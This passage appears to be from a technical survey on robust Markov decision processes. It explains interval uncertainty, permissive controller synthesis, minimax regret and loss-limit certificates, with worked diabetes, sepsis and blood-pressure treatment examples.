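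Dividing the error rate among the transitions widens the intervals only moderately, because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. With 1,000 transitions, each interval gets an error rate of 0.005% instead of 5%. At 100 observations, the half-width rises from 0.136 to 0.230, and it takes about 290 observations to bring it back to 0.136.

If patients in the depression trial were spread evenly, there would be about 53 observations per state-action pair. If each treatment could lead to five outcomes, the model would have about 1,500 transitions, and each probability interval would have a half-width of 0.32. That is too wide to verify a 2% loss limit, and tighter intervals would help but not enough to close the gap.

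### Rectangular uncertainty

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. Its uncertainty set contains every model whose probabilities lie within the bounds and add up to 1 for each state-action pair. The probabilities for one pair form a row, with one entry per next state.

This set is rectangular because each pair's row can take any value in its range regardless of the other rows. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with a set in which one action's probability is always twice another's, so fixing one row also fixes the other.

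Medical uncertainties are often linked in this way. A patient with an unusually high risk of stroke has a higher risk under every treatment, but a rectangular set also includes models in which the risk is high with tablets and low with injections. Including these unrealistic models leaves the floor valid but may make it lower than the evidence requires.

Researchers accept this because rectangularity lets them find the worst case one row at a time. Without it, even computing the worst-case value of a single policy is NP-hard in general, as Suilen and colleagues report. With rectangularity, the lowest value is also the same whether the probabilities stay fixed or change between visits, so a floor still holds if they vary within their intervals.

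### Finding the worst row

Robust value iteration repeats an ordinary Bellman update, but uses the least favourable row for each action:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ min over rows Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

For a three-state illustration, add permanent complications to the invented diabetes example. A year with complications is worth 0.50. Patients in control still have a 90% chance of staying there and a 10% chance of losing control, and suppose the analysts know these two numbers exactly. They have less data on patients who are out of control:

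| Treatment | In control next year | Out of control | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets, estimate | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tablets, interval | 0.46–0.54 | 0.41–0.49 | 0.01–0.09 |
| Injections, estimate | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Injections, interval | 0.52–0.68 | 0.27–0.43 | 0–0.13 |

The half-widths are 0.04 and 0.08. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,700 patients on tablets and 430 on injections are enough for all six intervals to hold simultaneously with 95% probability.

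Suilen and colleagues describe a greedy method for finding the worst row. For tablets, it works as follows:

1. Rank the next states from worst to best: complications, out of control, in control.
2. Give each state its lower bound: 0.01, 0.41 and 0.46. These add up to 0.88, which leaves 0.12 to distribute.
3. Raise the worst state to its upper bound. Complications go from 0.01 to 0.09, which uses 0.08.
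4. Give what is left to the next-worst state. Out of control goes from 0.41 to 0.45, and nothing remains for the best state.

The worst row for tablets is therefore 0.46 in control, 0.45 out of control and 0.09 with complications. The same steps for injections give 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13.

Robust value iteration starts with a value of 0 in every state and proceeds in rounds. The table shows the value of each treatment for a patient whose condition is out of control, and the next round uses the higher value.

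| Round | In control | Out of control, tablets | Out of control, injections | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.18 | 1.46 |
| Limit | 25.32 | 23.88 | 23.66 | 16.67 |

In the estimated model, injections are better. A patient whose condition is uncontrolled at the start has an expected value of 25.99 with injections every time and 25.61 with tablets. In the worst case, tablets are better, with 23.88 compared to 23.09 for injections. The estimated risk of complications is the same for both, but fewer patients received injections, so the risk with injections could be as high as 13%.

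The update can check a set of menus instead of a single policy by taking the minimum over the permitted actions. A menu with both treatments has a worst-case value of 23.09, which occurs when a doctor always prescribes injections. Song and Marrero prove that one model in the uncertainty set produces the lowest values in all states at once, so the check does not understate the worst case within that set.

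With a fixed performance floor, having less data makes the set of actions smaller. A floor of 23.5 excludes injections, but data on more patients might bring them back into the set. In the trial-based comparisons of treatment plans, less data had the opposite effect, because a treatment stayed in the set until there was enough evidence against it.

Galesloot and colleagues also build menus from worst-case probabilities, to keep learning software away from dangerous actions. They permit an action if the software could still reach its target safely with a required probability by making the safest choices afterwards. This test has the same weakness as a list of near-best actions, because it does not account for the risk from later choices.

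### Permissive controllers for one known model

Permissive controller synthesis avoids this weakness by requiring every compliant policy to meet the target. It comes from formal verification, the field concerned with proving that hardware and software behave as specified. As described earlier, Dräger and colleagues assign a penalty to each excluded action and minimise the total penalty with a mixed-integer program.

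In one example, a robot moves between four locations while another robot may block its way. The best route takes 3.5 moves on average. If the target is at most 5 moves on average, the program permits every direction except north from one location, and if the target is at most 16, it permits every direction.

The penalty for excluding an action can be static or dynamic. A static penalty is the same however rarely anyone visits the state, while a dynamic penalty weights each exclusion by how often the person would encounter it in the worst case. The dynamic penalty seems closer to what a doctor would care about, since a missing option matters little in a state that almost no patient reaches. In a model that assigns computing services to servers, the best menus had a dynamic penalty of just 0.001 because their restrictions applied only in unlikely situations.

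Dräger and colleagues also consider menus that vary at random. In the robot example, always withholding the extra option gives a penalty of 1. Withholding it only 70% of the time reduces the penalty to 0.7 and still meets the target of 5 moves. Software can follow such a rule, but a doctor would struggle to accept a system that offers a treatment to one patient and withholds it from an identical one.

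The investment example sets the target at 90% of the highest expected profit. The program excludes a single action, and an investor who buys shares immediately can choose freely afterward. Finding the menus took 12 seconds for a model with 10,868 states and 209 seconds for one with 21,593, compared with about 1 and 2 seconds for finding a single best strategy.

With one known model, a floor at 90% of the optimum is the same as a 10% loss limit from the starting state. The two differ when there are several possible models, because each model has its own optimum.

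The environment in these models can also make choices. For example, a market can temporarily ban the investor. The guarantee holds whatever the environment chooses, but every probability in the model is still exact.

### Adding the intervals to the program

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Robust Permissive Controller Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, remove that assumption. Their robot has to reach a goal with at least a required probability p. The program has the same structure as Milani Fard and Pineau's. The variable y(s, a) marks permitted actions with a 1, x(s) stands for the lowest probability of reaching the goal from s, and every menu must contain at least one action. The program maximises Σ y(s, a) subject to three further constraints:

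x(start) ≥ p

x(s) = 1, for every goal state

x(s) ≤ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) + M (1 − y(s, a)), for every other state, every action and every row within the intervals

M is a large number that makes the last constraint nonbinding for excluded actions. For reward-based targets, the program adds r(s, a) to the right side.

The intervals contain infinitely many rows, so the program cannot list them all. For fixed values of x, however, the sum is linear in the row, so its minimum occurs at a corner of the permitted range. Huynh and colleagues' first version has one constraint per corner. Two next states give only two corners, but with equally wide intervals, ten next states give 252 and fourteen give 3,432.

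Their other version uses linear programming duality, which replaces a minimisation with an equivalent maximisation. For each state-action pair, the solver chooses a cutoff λ and nonnegative numbers u(s′) and t(s′) for each next state, subject to

λ + u(s′) − t(s′) ≤ x(s′)

x(s) ≤ λ + Σ [ low(s′) u(s′) − high(s′) t(s′) ] + M (1 − y(s, a))

Here low and high are the interval's bounds. Whatever values the solver chooses, the expression λ + Σ [...] never exceeds the true worst case, and the best choice equals it. The solver therefore cannot overstate x(s). The number of constraints grows only in proportion to the number of next states.

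The tablets row shows that this gives the same result as the greedy method. The cutoff is the value of the state where the probability ran out, which is 23.88 for out of control. Being in control is worth 1.45 more than the cutoff, and complications are worth 7.21 less. The expression therefore equals 23.88 + 0.46 × 1.45 − 0.09 × 7.21 = 23.89, the same expected value as under the worst row.

For goals without discounting, the program as printed lacks a condition to rule out loops that never reach the goal. If an action always leaves the robot where it is, the last constraint becomes x(s) ≤ x(s), which holds even for x(s) = 1, although a robot that keeps taking this action never reaches the goal. Dräger and colleagues add variables to rule out such loops, but Huynh and colleagues do not, and their proof does not account for them. Their software must give dead ends a value of 0, because otherwise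 no action in their worked example could fail. They do not explain how it treats loops that the robot could choose to stay in. The problem does not arise with a discount factor below 1, as in the diabetes example.

In that worked example, a robot can take a fast route that succeeds with an estimated probability of 0.78, or a medium one that needs two successful steps. If each probability can be off by 0.1, the fast route succeeds with probability at least 0.68. If the required probability is 0.65, the menu contains only the fast route. Either lowering the requirement to 0.6 or reducing the uncertainty to 0.05 admits both routes.

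### Benchmarks

Huynh and colleagues tested both versions on a laptop, using four kinds of navigation problem: an aircraft avoiding another aircraft, a vehicle that has to stay in contact with its controller, a robot crossing a grid with traps, and a robot crossing a warehouse in a limited number of steps. The table gives the smallest and largest models for the first two problems and only the largest for the other two.

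| Problem | States | Available pairs | Permitted pairs | Seconds, corners | Seconds, duality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, up to 10 next states | 328 | 984 | About 970 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| Aircraft, up to 14 next states | 640 | 1,632 | About 1,620 | 145.4 | 4.3 |
| Vehicle, smallest grid | 279 | 727 | About 705 | 0.6 | 5.3 |
| Vehicle, largest grid | 567 | 1,543 | About 1,505 | 2,564.7 | 4,030.2 |
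| Grid with traps | 113,036 | 113,124 | At least 113,036 | 3.2 | 14.8 |
| Warehouse | 11,012 | 15,018 | About 15,000 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

Duality is much faster for the aircraft problem with many possible next states, where listing the corners takes 2.8 million constraints. Listing the corners is faster in the other problems, where each action has few next states.

The number of states is a poor measure of how hard a model is to solve. The abstract mentions hundreds of thousands of states, but the largest model has 113,036. It has only 88 more state-action pairs than states, so almost every state offers a single action and there is little to optimize. The largest vehicle model has 567 states but many choices, and solving it took about 43 minutes with corners and 67 with duality.

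The same caution applies to the finding that the menus keep 97% or more of all available actions. In the grid with traps, menus with only one action in every state would keep 99.9%. Huynh and colleagues therefore also report the share of available actions that the menus permit in reachable states with at least two options. This share is 87% to 96% for the aircraft and 99.9% in the warehouse, but only 32% to 35% for the vehicle, which would be about one action in a state that has three.

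In several problems, this share also depends on which version of the program produced the menus. For the largest grid with traps, it is 50% with the corners version and 67% with the duality version, although both maximise the same total. As in the ten-decision example, menus of equal total size can leave a person with different amounts of choice where it matters.

### A floor that is too low and too high

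The floor is guaranteed for every model within the intervals, even if a person always makes the worst permitted choice. If the intervals are estimated from data with a joint confidence of 95%, the floor holds with at least 95% probability, provided the states and the records are sound. Each floor applies from only one starting state, so patients who start in different states need separate floors.

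A fixed floor suits problems with an external standard, such as a maximum acceptable risk of collision. Treatment decisions rarely have one, and the diabetes example shows how hard it is to choose a number. For a patient who starts out of control, the optimal value is 23.88 in the least favourable model and 28.82 in the most favourable. If the floor is set at 25, the program returns no menus, because in some models within the intervals even choosing the best treatment every time would yield less than 25.

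A floor of 23 is achievable and permits both treatments. But the intervals also allow a model in which injections work as well as possible and tablets work as badly as possible. In that model, a doctor who always prescribes tablets achieves 23.88 when 28.82 was achievable, a loss of almost five years of healthy life. Always prescribing tablets still meets the floor despite this loss, because 23.88 is above 23.

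Raising the floor does not help, because the highest achievable floor, 23.88, excludes injections. Only tablets remain, so the same loss of almost five years becomes unavoidable in that model.

One alternative is a standard that varies with the model. Galesloot and colleagues build on safe policy improvement, which requires a new policy to do at least about as well as current practice in every plausible model. A hospital could reasonably ask for that, but current practice may be far worse than the best policy in a given model.

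## A loss limit measured against each possible model's own optimum

In the diabetes example with intervals, a doctor could meet a floor of 23 and the patient could still lose almost five years of healthy life, because some of the possible models allowed far more than 23. Song and Marrero therefore compare the menus in each model with the best policy for that model, and require the difference to stay within the loss limit in every model of the uncertainty set.

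### The largest loss in any model

Write V∗(s, M) for the optimal value from state s in model M, and W(s, M) for the worst-case value of the menus in that model. The loss from s is

L(s) = max over models M of [ V∗(s, M) − W(s, M) ]

A set-valued policy is safe if L(s) is within the limit in every state. Both values in the brackets come from the same model. If a patient's outlook is poor under every treatment in some model, the optimal value in that model is also low, so the poor outlook does not by itself make the menus unsafe.

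For a patient in the diabetes example whose blood sugar is out of control, the largest loss from always prescribing tablets is the 4.94 years just mentioned. The loss from always prescribing injections is largest when injections work as badly as the intervals allow and tablets work as well as the intervals allow. Tablets would then achieve 27.98 years and injections 23.09, a loss of 4.89. A menu with both treatments has the larger of these two losses, 4.94 years.

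No menu can therefore meet a limit below 4.89. A limit of 4.90 permits only injections, whereas the highest achievable floor permitted only tablets. A limit of 5 permits both treatments. Limits this high are of no use to a doctor, but they reflect the uncertainty about which treatment is better. More data would narrow the intervals. As long as the new intervals lie inside the old ones, the loss of a given set of menus cannot rise, so any menus that were safe remain safe.

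### Minimax regret

In decision theory, regret is the shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. Xu and Mannor (2009), in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes*, apply the idea to MDPs with unknown rewards. They measure the gap in performance between a policy chosen before the rewards are known and the best policy for the true rewards. A minimax-regret policy minimizes the largest possible gap. Xu and Mannor prove that computing one is NP-hard, and they propose algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions.

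In the diabetes example, always prescribing injections has the smallest worst-case regret of any fixed rule, 4.89. Tossing a coin at every visit lowers this to about 3.1, because neither treatment's worst model would apply to all of the patient's years. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020), which also covers uncertain transitions, notes that hedging between possibilities generally requires such randomised policies.

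Hedging in this way is not possible with menus, because a doctor may choose the same permitted treatment every time. Song and Marrero show that safe menus exist only if a fixed policy with one action per state is safe, since removing actions from safe menus keeps them safe. The smallest loss limit that any menus can meet is therefore the smallest worst-case regret of any fixed policy. For higher limits, they look for the menus with the most actions, whereas minimax regret gives a single policy.

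### Preparing several policies in advance

Regret can fall sharply if someone learns the true model before starting. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, describe a rescue team that trains for several possible layouts of a disaster area. An assessment on site reveals which roads are blocked, and the team then follows the most suitable of its k prepared plans. The aim is to choose the plans π₁ to πₖ that minimise

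max over models M of [ min over i of ( V∗(M) − V(M, πᵢ) ) ]

In the diabetes example, a separate plan for each treatment would reduce this regret to zero, because the doctor would know which treatment works better before prescribing either.

Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even for one plan, using a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every one of a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The researchers create one model per clause and one state per variable, with "true" and "false" as the two actions, so each policy is an assignment. A policy earns a reward in a clause's model only if it satisfies that clause. Each clause is easy to satisfy on its own, so the optimal value is the same in every model, and a policy without regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

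The KAPS algorithm runs one search inside another. The outer search divides the models into k groups, and the inner search looks for a policy with low regret for each group by requiring or forbidding one action at a time. To save work, the inner search also solves each model separately under the current restrictions. If these separate solutions have more regret than the best plan found so far, no shared policy under those restrictions can improve on that plan, so the search skips those policies.

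With a single policy and five minutes per problem, KAPS proved its answer optimal in nine of 13 test problems, compared with three for an earlier mixed-integer program. In a rescue problem with 12 possible layouts, it found a policy with a worst-case regret of 0.34, while the best alternative method reached 0.49. Adding a second policy reduced regret the most in all six kinds of problem and eliminated it in two.

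In *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) let software find out during use which of several prepared policies works best. Their introductory example is a device with an unknown amount of slip between 0 and 1, which the user can correct in steps of one eighth. The worst-case regret is 1/4 with one available correction, 1/16 with three and 1/64 with five. But in a simulated data centre with ten prepared policies, the software had identified the best one in only about half of the runs after 10,000 trials, although the policies it recommended performed almost as well.

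A doctor cannot repeat a patient's treatment 10,000 times, and no assessment before treatment reveals the patient's true risks. Menus are meant for this situation, where a person makes a new choice at each step and the true model stays unknown.

### Why checking a set of menus is hard

When there are only a few possible models, an analyst can easily check the menus by computing the loss in each model, which is the optimal value minus the menus' worst-case value. Intervals contain infinitely many models, and the previous section handled them by finding the worst row for each action separately. This no longer works if the same uncertain row affects both the optimal policy and the worst choices from the menus. A less favourable row lowers both values, and the loss grows only if the menus' worst-case value falls by more than the optimal value.

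The diabetes example avoids this difficulty because the probabilities for tablets have no effect on a doctor who always prescribes injections. Engelen and colleagues show that comparing two policies takes only polynomial time when they share no uncertain row. They also give a small example of what happens when they do share one. From the starting state, a process moves to a dead end with probability x and to a goal worth 2 otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.5. One policy returns from the dead end to the start, and the other policy stops there and earns nothing more. The first is ahead by

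x(1 − x) / (4 − x)

This is zero at x = 0, because neither policy ever reaches the dead end, and zero at x = 1, because neither ever reaches the goal. In between it is positive and peaks at 7 − 4√3, about 0.07, near x = 0.54. An analyst who checked only the endpoints would conclude that the policies are equally good.

Song and Marrero prove that the same thing can happen to the loss measured against the optimal policy. Their model has three states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a menu with one action in each state. Only one transition row is uncertain, and its permitted values form a quadrilateral.

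| Uncertain row | Optimal value | Value under the menus | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner (0.20, 0.10, 0.70) | 9.06 | 7.72 | 1.34 |
| Corner (0.20, 0.50, 0.30) | 0.12 | −1.31 | 1.43 |
| Inside (0.21, 0.275, 0.515) | 4.13 | 2.50 | 1.63 |

The other two corners give smaller losses, 1.11 and 0.95. With a loss limit of 1.5, the menus would pass at all four corners and still be unsafe. For a fixed floor, checking the corners is enough, and Huynh and colleagues' program for interval MDPs relies on this.

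An exact test has to consider every row in the range. Song and Marrero write it as a system of equations and inequalities whose unknowns are the rewards, the transition probabilities and the two values of each state, V∗ and W. The constraints keep rewards and probabilities within their intervals, impose the Bellman equations for V∗ and W, and require the two values to differ by more than the limit in at least one state. Any solution is a possible model in which the menus exceed the loss limit, so the menus are safe if the system has no solution.

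The equations are quadratic because they multiply unknown probabilities by unknown values. With n states and m state-action pairs, there are (n + 1)m + 2n unknowns, or 40,600 for 100 states with four actions each. Song and Marrero ran the test on 730 sets of menus for models with at most three states. It gave the correct result in 709 cases and reached the five-second time limit in the other 21, all of which came from one three-state model.

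Song and Marrero also prove that finding a model in which the menus fail is NP-hard, even if every menu contains a single action and all rewards are known. Their proof uses the Max-Cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Each point i gets two uncertain probabilities, xᵢ and yᵢ, in separate rows. They construct a process whose loss is proportional to the sum of two parts. The first adds a fixed amount for each point where x and y are both 0 or both 1, and the second adds 1 for each link whose ends have different values. The fixed amount is larger than the number of links, so the loss is greatest when x and y agree at every point, and their values then divide the points into two groups.

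For a triangle, the fixed amount is 4. The best division separates two of the three links, so the sum can reach 3 × 4 + 2 = 14. This violates a limit corresponding to 13.5, but nothing violates one corresponding to 14.5, because no division separates all three links. A fast method for finding violations would therefore solve Max-Cut, for which nobody knows a fast method. Engelen and colleagues independently prove a similar result by a different route. The problem stays hard even when the menus leave no choice, so the difficulty comes from the uncertain model, not from the person's freedom to choose.

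### Two bounds that are quick to compute

Song and Marrero therefore work with certificates, which are upper bounds on the loss. The menus are safe if the bound is within the limit, and may still be safe if it is not.

The simplest certificate treats the two values separately. Let V⁺(s) be the highest optimal value in any model and W⁻(s) the lowest worst-case value of the menus in any model. Robust value iteration gives both. In every model, the optimal value is at most V⁺ and the worst-case value is at least W⁻, so

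L(s) ≤ V⁺(s) − W⁻(s)

This is the separated bound. It can be far too high, because its two values may come from different models. Suppose there is one state with one action, the reward is an unknown number r between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.5. The total discounted reward is r + 0.5r + 0.25r + …, or 2r. The loss is always 0, because there is only one action. But V⁺ is 2, from the model with r = 1, and W⁻ is 0, from the model with r = 0, so the separated bound is 2.

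Song and Marrero's other certificate, the coupled bound, removes part of this error. In any single model, let a′ be an optimal action in state s and a the worst permitted action. If they are the same action, their rewards and transition rows are also the same. Subtracting the two Bellman equations then cancels the reward and leaves only the later loss:

V∗(s) − W(s) = γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [ V∗(s′) − W(s′) ]

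If the actions differ, the method falls back on separate bounds. Write G⁺(s, a′) for the highest possible reward of a′ plus the highest discounted expectation of V⁺, and G⁻(s, a) for the lowest possible reward of a plus the lowest discounted expectation of W⁻. The coupled bound g(s) is the largest of these numbers over all available a′ and all permitted a:

γ × max over rows Σ P(s′ | s, a) g(s′), if a′ = a

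G⁺(s, a′) − G⁻(s, a), if a′ ≠ a

In the example with one action, only the case a′ = a occurs. The bound must satisfy g = 0.5g, so it is 0, which is the true loss.

For the patient with uncontrolled diabetes, the bounds are as follows.

| Menu | True loss | Coupled bound | Separated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tablets | 4.94 | 4.94 | 4.94 |
| Injections | 4.89 | 5.59 | 5.72 |
| Both | 4.94 | 5.59 | 5.72 |

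Both bounds are exact for tablets, because the same model makes injections as good as possible and tablets as bad as possible. For injections, the separated bound subtracts their worst case from their best case, which cannot both be true. The coupled bound compares injections with tablets rather than with themselves, but it still overestimates what tablets could achieve later.

The coupled bound is never higher than the separated one. It is lower in a state only if the same action is both the best available in the optimistic calculation and the worst permitted in the pessimistic one. Injections meet this condition because their intervals are wider.

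The separated bound also cannot fall below V⁺(s) − V⁻(s) for any set of menus, where V⁻(s) is the lowest optimal value in any model. When the transition probabilities are known and every reward is uncertain by h in either direction, this minimum is 2h / (1 − γ). In a treatment model with γ = 0.97 and h = 0.01 for each year's reward, the minimum is 0.67 years. A hospital with a stricter limit could not use the separated bound to certify any set of menus, even if the treatments were identical.

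### Building the menus

The construction starts from menus that pass the chosen test and enlarges them. With the separated bound and independent intervals, it works as follows:

1. Compute V⁺ and subtract the loss limit from it to obtain a target total for each state.
2. In each state, permit every action that reaches the target even with its lowest reward and worst row, assuming that the person earns exactly the target from the next state on.
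3. If some state has no such action, discard all the menus. Start instead from the policy with the highest worst-case value, which has one action per state, and check its bound.
4. Add one missing action to one menu and compute the bound again for all states.
5. Keep the action if the bound is within the limit in every state. Otherwise discard it.
6. Stop when no remaining addition passes.

Like Milani Fard and Pineau's conservative policy, step 2 assumes that later choices use up the whole loss limit. The policy in step 3 has a bound of exactly V⁺ − V⁻, the smallest possible for any menus. If this policy fails the separated test, no menus can pass it.

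An action that fails in step 5 cannot pass later, because adding other actions never lowers the bound. The method can therefore go through the missing actions once in a fixed order, or try all of them in every round and add the one that leaves the most room below the limit. In a model with 128 states and four actions each, the fixed order takes at most 385 checks, while the repeated search could take almost 74,000. With either approach, no action can be added to the final menus without failing the test, but different additions might have produced larger menus.

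If the construction finds no starting policy that passes, Song and Marrero try to prove that no safe menus exist, using a short list of models from the uncertainty set. They first assume that some safe policy exists. An action cannot belong to that policy if, in any model on the list, its one-step loss plus the smallest loss that must follow exceeds the limit. Deleting such actions can raise the smallest possible loss in earlier states, which may lead to further deletions. If a state runs out of actions, no safe policy exists, and so no safe menu does either.

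Suppose a single decision has two actions, with rewards 1 + 0.03θ and 1 − 0.03θ, where θ can be anything from −1 to 1. At θ = 1 the second action loses 0.06, and at θ = −1 the first action loses the same amount. If the limit is 0.03, each action exceeds it in one of these two models, so no safe menu exists. If the method finds neither safe menus nor a proof of this kind, the case remains unresolved.

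### How much choice independent intervals leave

Song and Marrero first tested the construction on random models small enough for an exact answer. The models had one or two states, two to four actions per state and a discount factor of 0.5. Each reward and probability had an interval of width 0.25. They tried three loss limits on each of ten models, and safe menus existed in all 30 cases.

The separated bound could certify menus in 26 cases. In all 26, the construction that accepts the addition with the most room below the limit found as many actions as the exact method. When Song and Marrero tested every possible set of menus with the coupled bound, they found the exact maximum in all 30 cases.

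These limits of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 were generous, because no policy's total discounted reward can exceed 2 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.5. A stricter test used 213 cases with limits set at the points where one more action becomes acceptable, so that even a slightly loose bound could make the construction miss an action. The construction matched the reference in 166 cases, found fewer actions in 12 and returned no menus in 35.

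A larger experiment used 432 random models with 1 to 128 states and two or four actions per state. The rewards and probabilities were known exactly or to within ±0.05 or ±0.25. The discount factor was 0.9 and the loss limit was 0.5.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| The separated bound certifies menus | 64 |
| Only the coupled bound certifies menus | 23 |
| A safe policy exists, but neither bound certifies it | 18 |
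| No safe menus exist | 244 |
| Unresolved | 83 |

Of the 64 cases in the first row, 48 had no uncertainty. Only 39 of the 384 models with some uncertainty received certified menus, and none of these 39 had eight or more states. Better bounds would not have helped much, because 201 of the 240 uncertain models with eight or more states had no safe menus.

The experiment's design explains part of this. A total loss of 0.5 at a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to 0.05 per step, which is no more than the smaller uncertainty in the rewards. The intervals for the probabilities also kept the same width as the models grew. With 32 states, the average transition probability is about 3%, so an interval of 5 or 25 percentage points in each direction starts at zero for most transitions and lets an action lead mainly to good states or mainly to bad ones. Intervals based on patient counts would often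 be narrower for rare events. Still, the result fits the calculation for the diabetes example, where hundreds of patients per treatment were far too few for a useful limit.

### The sepsis simulator

Song and Marrero also used a published simulator of sepsis treatment, with 144 states and eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors. They left the patient's glucose level out of the state and treated both glucose level and diabetes status as uncertain. This gave ten models, and the intervals for rewards and probabilities covered all ten.

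With a loss limit of 96.88 on the simulator's reward scale, the menus kept 950 of the 1,152 state-action pairs. Menus computed from only the average of the ten models kept all 1,152, but they exceeded the limit in 11 of 12 models sampled from the full intervals.

Readers can learn little about sepsis treatment from the high share of permitted actions, because the limit is very loose. Song and Marrero chose a limit high enough for the starting menus to include at least one action in every state. At about twice that limit, even the starting menus would include every action. No safe menus exist at limits of 0.1, 0.5 or 1, even when the intervals are shrunk to a quarter of their width.

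The intervals make the problem look harder than it is. At full width, the separated bound cannot certify any menus at a limit below 26.41, but the optimal policy for the average model loses less than 4.45 in each of the ten models. The bound is much larger partly because the intervals allow models that combine one patient type's response to antibiotics with another's response to ventilation, a combination no real patient has.

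Removing these combinations would not be enough to reach a limit of 1. At full width, the impossibility proof uses only the ten original models and shows that every fixed policy loses more than 1.34 in at least one of them. The patient types need different treatment. A doctor can measure glucose and ask about diabetes, so it would be better to put this information back into the state or, as Lutz and colleagues suggest, to prepare a separate policy for each type.

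### Uncertainty that several actions share

The same unknown quantity often affects several actions. Suppose one treatment has a reward of ξ and another ξ − 0.01, where ξ depends on the patient's general health and lies somewhere between 0.8 and 1. Choosing the second treatment loses 0.01 whatever ξ is. If the two rewards were given independent intervals, the first could be 1 while the second is 0.79, and the computed loss would be 0.21.

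Song and Marrero handle this with parametric families. A parameter θ, which may consist of several numbers, determines all rewards and transition probabilities at once, so each value of θ gives a complete model. To compare a rival action a′ with a permitted action a, they bound the whole difference between them under the same θ:

r(s, a′) − r(s, a) + γ Σ [ P(s′ | s, a′) − P(s′ | s, a) ] V∗(s′)

The rewards, probabilities and optimal values all depend on θ. Anything the two actions share cancels before the method computes the largest difference. In the example, ξ cancels and the bound is 0.01.

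Since θ can take infinitely many values, the method divides its range into regions called cells and computes a bound that holds throughout each one:

1. Choose cells that cover the whole range, including its edges.
2. In each cell, compute upper and lower bounds on the optimal values, and drop any rival action that cannot be optimal there.
3. Bound the one-step loss ℓ(s, a) of each permitted action by comparing it with the remaining rivals.
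4. Add up current and later losses with the recursion below.
5. Take the largest result over all cells. If it exceeds the limit, split the cell responsible and repeat.

The recursion has the same form as the one for a single known model, with the largest possible losses in place of exact ones:

B(s) = max over permitted a of [ ℓ(s, a) + γ max over rows Σ P(s′ | s, a) B(s′) ]

Testing many individual values of θ would not be enough, because the loss could be higher between them. Splitting cells tightens the bounds, since the values vary less within a smaller cell. In the example with ξ, bounding the two treatments separately limits the loss to 0.01 plus the width of the cell, so using ten cells of width 0.02 would lower the bound from 0.21 to 0.03. Comparing the treatments directly gives the exact answer with a single cell.

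The procedure for building the menus changes little. It starts from policies that are optimal for selected values of θ, or from the actions with the smallest bounds on their one-step loss. It then tries adding each missing action once, from the lowest loss bound to the highest, and rechecks all cells after every addition.

Song and Marrero tested this on versions of the ten small models in which a single parameter determines all the uncertain numbers. Certificates based on the direct comparison reached the largest safe number of actions in 28 of 30 cases with one cell, and in all 30 with up to eight cells.

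The number of cells can grow quickly with the number of parameters. Dividing each parameter's range into eight parts gives eight cells for one parameter but 512 for three, and every new action has to be checked in all of them. The analyst also has to know how the parameters affect each treatment. If no model in the family describes the true patient, the loss limit no longer applies, however small the cells are.

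## Blood-pressure treatment under uncertain forecasts

Song and Marrero also applied the method for shared parameters to the realistic problem of choosing ten years of blood-pressure drugs for patients whose future blood pressure and cholesterol are unknown. Independent intervals would suit this problem poorly because a faster rise in blood pressure increases the risk of stroke under every treatment.

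### The patients and the model

Song and Marrero adapted a model from *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* (Garcia, Steimle and colleagues, 2021). The model uses US health survey data on 4,590 Black and White adults aged 40 to 60 with no earlier heart attack or stroke, who represent 66.5 million people. Each patient has a separate MDP with ten yearly decisions and ten health states. Six of the states are for living patients: no cardiovascular history, past coronary heart disease, past stroke, both, surviving a coronary event that year, and surviving a stroke that year. The other four cover death from different causes and the time after death.

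Each year the doctor chooses up to five standard doses from five classes of drug: thiazides, beta blockers, calcium channel blockers, ACE inhibitors and angiotensin receptor blockers (ARBs). Several doses can come from the same class, but the model rules out taking ACE inhibitors and ARBs together because the combination may be harmful. This leaves 196 options, including no treatment.

Rewards are in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which weight each year of life by its quality, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A year's reward is the quality weight of the patient's health state minus a small penalty for the burden of taking the drugs. After the tenth year, the model adds the QALYs the patient can expect for the rest of life. The discount factor is 0.97.

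The patient's risk factors determine the yearly probability q of a coronary event or stroke without treatment:

q = 0.082 × logistic(a + bS² + cS + eC/H)

S is systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading), C is total cholesterol and H is HDL, the "good" cholesterol. The logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−u)), turns any number u into a probability. The coefficients a, b, c and e depend on characteristics such as age, sex and smoking. Coronary events account for 70% of the risk and strokes for 30%.

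Treatment multiplies the probability of each event by R^(D/20), where D is the predicted drop in systolic pressure in mmHg and R is the relative risk after a drop of 20 mmHg. If R were 0.5, a drug that lowers the pressure by 10 mmHg would multiply the risk by 0.71.

A treatment is inadmissible if it would push systolic pressure below 120 or diastolic pressure (the lower number) below 55, because the benefit of going lower is not well established. Leaving a patient untreated is admissible only up to 150 systolic and 90 diastolic. If every option breaks these rules, the model defaults to no treatment. For 34.5 million adults, going untreated is the only admissible option in every year. The results cover the other 32.0 million, who are represented by 2,443 of the survey patients.

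### Three uncertain forecasts

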